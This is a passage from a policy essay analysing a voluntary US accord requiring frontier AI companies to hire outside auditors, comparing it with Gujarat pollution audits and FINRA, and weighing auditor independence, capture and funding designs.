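| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write undemanding standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Miss the date, because it is only an aim |

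The reported terms set no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December, have no completed audit a year later, and still have kept its promise. The terms also don't require it to publish the results. The White House said the controls would monitor models "around critical areas", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined those areas.

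### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One developer might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit to outside checks on their own work.

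Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so strict entry requirements for auditors would probably bring it business. Those requirements could also favour established audit firms over small research groups such as METR, which may understand the models better. Desai's criticism is still correct. Gujarat's auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, yet 29% of the readings they reported falsely showed legal compliance. This shows that accreditation alone would not be enough, and the accord's complete lack of such rules is hardly reassuring.

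A low audit price was a warning sign in Gujarat, and it could be one for AI too. METR's November review of Anthropic took more than 27 person-weeks to answer a question about the pace of research. If a hospital learned that a developer's auditor had spent two weeks on the whole company, it would have good reason to doubt the result. The accord could help buyers by requiring each company to disclose its auditor's fee and hours.

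Even when an auditor reports honestly, someone has to act on the findings. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants companies to be obliged to fix what the testers find. Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a factory's electricity, but an auditor under the accord can only report to the board.

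### The case for starting voluntarily

Mark Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start. In September, a law was unlikely because Trump opposed one and Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. A law that locked in today's tests could also become obsolete, while companies and auditors can start now and learn which methods are useful.

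The accord has also become more specific in just over two months, and its text refers to future "laws or regulations". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it leaves questions unanswered.

Whether this is a good argument depends on whether the accord leads to binding rules. If it does, a weak first version does little harm, but the accord could also become a reason not to write any. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that he considered the work finished. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and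 industry accord*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The chemical industry's experience supports the sceptics. Its Responsible Care programme ran for 16 years before it required outside certification, and AI companies can't expect to have that long to get their audits right.

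### A self-regulator modelled on Wall Street's

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to fill some of the accord's gaps themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that month that such a body's success would depend on design choices that people were already making. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

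Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which cites a report by the technology news site The Information. The body would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. Wallstreetcn's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that it would specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. That could make some vague commitments verifiable.

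The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its members fund it, but US law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to join. FINRA writes rules, licenses individual brokers, inspects firms and punishes those that break the rules. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation. The SEC supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions.

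| Power | FINRA | The planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law for most brokerages | Voluntary, with terms still undecided |
| Writing rules | Yes, under SEC supervision | Yes, without government oversight |
| Inspection | Can demand records and testimony | May run its own tests, but this is undecided |
| Licensing | Individual brokers | Outside auditors |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not yet set out |

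Expulsion from FINRA usually ends a firm's business with the public, but a developer that left the AI authority could keep selling its models and would lose only whatever reputation membership had brought. The companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to Wallstreetcn, the White House drafted an executive order to create a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new measures.

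The authority could create penalties by contract. For example, each member might deposit $50 million and forfeit it if the authority confirmed a serious breach. In the earlier example, a careless developer gained $5 million by promising tests and skipping them. With a 20% chance of being caught, it would forfeit $10 million on average, so cheating would leave it $5 million worse off. Gujarat's regulator similarly made some factories post a bank guarantee against future pollution.

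### Capture and exclusion

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. The danger is obvious here, since three of the companies under inspection would create the inspector and may also pay for it. Hiring independent experts would also be hard, because anyone with enough experience to do the job will probably have ties to a developer or an auditor. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, both experts in the subject, were reported candidates for scientific adviser, though some people on the list had not yet been approached. Barnes runs METR, which might need the authority's certification, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

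Government supervision reduces this risk, but it can still fail. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business that FINRA says it had no power to inspect. An AI authority that tested only the models a company sells could similarly miss a dangerous model that the company uses internally.

Rivals have the opposite worry, that the authority will be strict with everyone except its founders. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The concern is reasonable, even though Cohere competes with those laboratories. Meta and many developers of open models would reportedly fall outside the first round of assessments. If their models later crossed the authority's thresholds, these developers could face standards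 they had no part in writing.

A fixed cost also burdens small companies more. A $3 million audit would take less than 0.01% of the revenue of a developer that earns $40 billion a year, but 3% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because they can also build dangerous models. A better rule would require audits based on what a model can do and set the fee according to the company's revenue.

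### Four ways to pay an auditor

Whether an auditor can be trusted depends less on who pays than on who can hire and dismiss the auditor. A company could pay for an entire audit and have little influence over it if someone else chose the auditor and set the fee.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays | The company | Quick to arrange, and the company may share more with someone it trusts | The auditor can lose the client by reporting bad news |
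| Pooled fund | Whoever runs the fund | No single company can withhold the fee | Developers that run the fund together may prefer lenient auditors |
| Insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer loses money if the audit misses a danger | It cares only about losses it covers, and may keep the findings private |
| Government assigns | A public agency | The company can't dismiss the auditor, and the agency may be able to act on the findings | Political pressure and a shortage of expert staff |

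The accord leaves companies with the first design, which failed in Gujarat. A pooled fund with random assignment is the closest to what worked there, but it would be hard to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of factories, so no single factory mattered much to an auditor. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and perhaps as few qualified auditors. An auditor who angered one developer would soon have to deal with it again, or might want a job there.

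Insurers have more reason than developers to want an accurate audit. But they have little reason to pay for the expensive tests that matter most, because their policies would cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe.

The government has the clearest authority to assign auditors. However, the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government can have its own quarrel with a developer, and choosing the developer's auditor would give an official another way to punish it. Random selection from an approved list would limit that power. Staffing is also a problem, as some people planning the new authority reportedly doubt that the government's existing testing centre has the resources to keep up with frontier models.

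Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk has suggested developers test each other's models, including those of the leading Chinese companies. This could counter leniency, because a rival has good reason to look hard for faults. But a rival also has a reason to exaggerate them, and companies that expect to be tested in return may tacitly agree to go easy on one another. A rival would be better suited to running repeat checks than to serving as the main auditor, since someone neutral could then verify each fault it claimed to find.

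The largest companies could easily afford to pay into a fund. If each of the six signatories contributed $10 million a year, Anthropic's share would equal about 80 minutes of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. But the companies would have to give up choosing their auditor, which presumably matters much more to them than the money.

### Would a shared duty end competition on governance?

If the six companies meet the December deadline, a hospital won't be able to distinguish them by asking whether they have an outside auditor. All six will have one, just as every serious bidder has a SOC 2 report. Companies could still compete on what they let the auditor do. For example, Anthropic's embedded evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto, and a rival could match that or allow fewer redactions.

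A shared duty could also help buyers judge a company that doesn't publish its audit result. Buyers can treat an unpublished result as bad news only if they know it exists. If all six companies had to finish an audit by 30 June, the hospital would know in July that there were six results, and a company that withheld its own would look as if it had something to hide. The accord's lack of a finishing date is one of its most serious omissions for buyers, because a company can always reply that its auditor is still working.

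The results would also have to be comparable. One auditor might examine only the cybersecurity controls around a single model, while another examined a whole company, and both might report that the controls were satisfactory. The planned authority could write common criteria that would let the hospital compare the results. Los Angeles restaurants all faced the same compulsory inspection, and they competed harder on hygiene once diners could see the grades.

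When buyers can compare grades, companies gain more from a good grade and have more reason to look for a lenient grader. Banks were so eager to find a ratings agency that would give them the top mark partly because the agencies all used similar scales. Restaurants in Los Angeles couldn't choose their county inspectors, yet a suspicious number still scored exactly 90. A common scale for AI audits would create the same temptation, and under the accord the companies would be free to choose their auditors.
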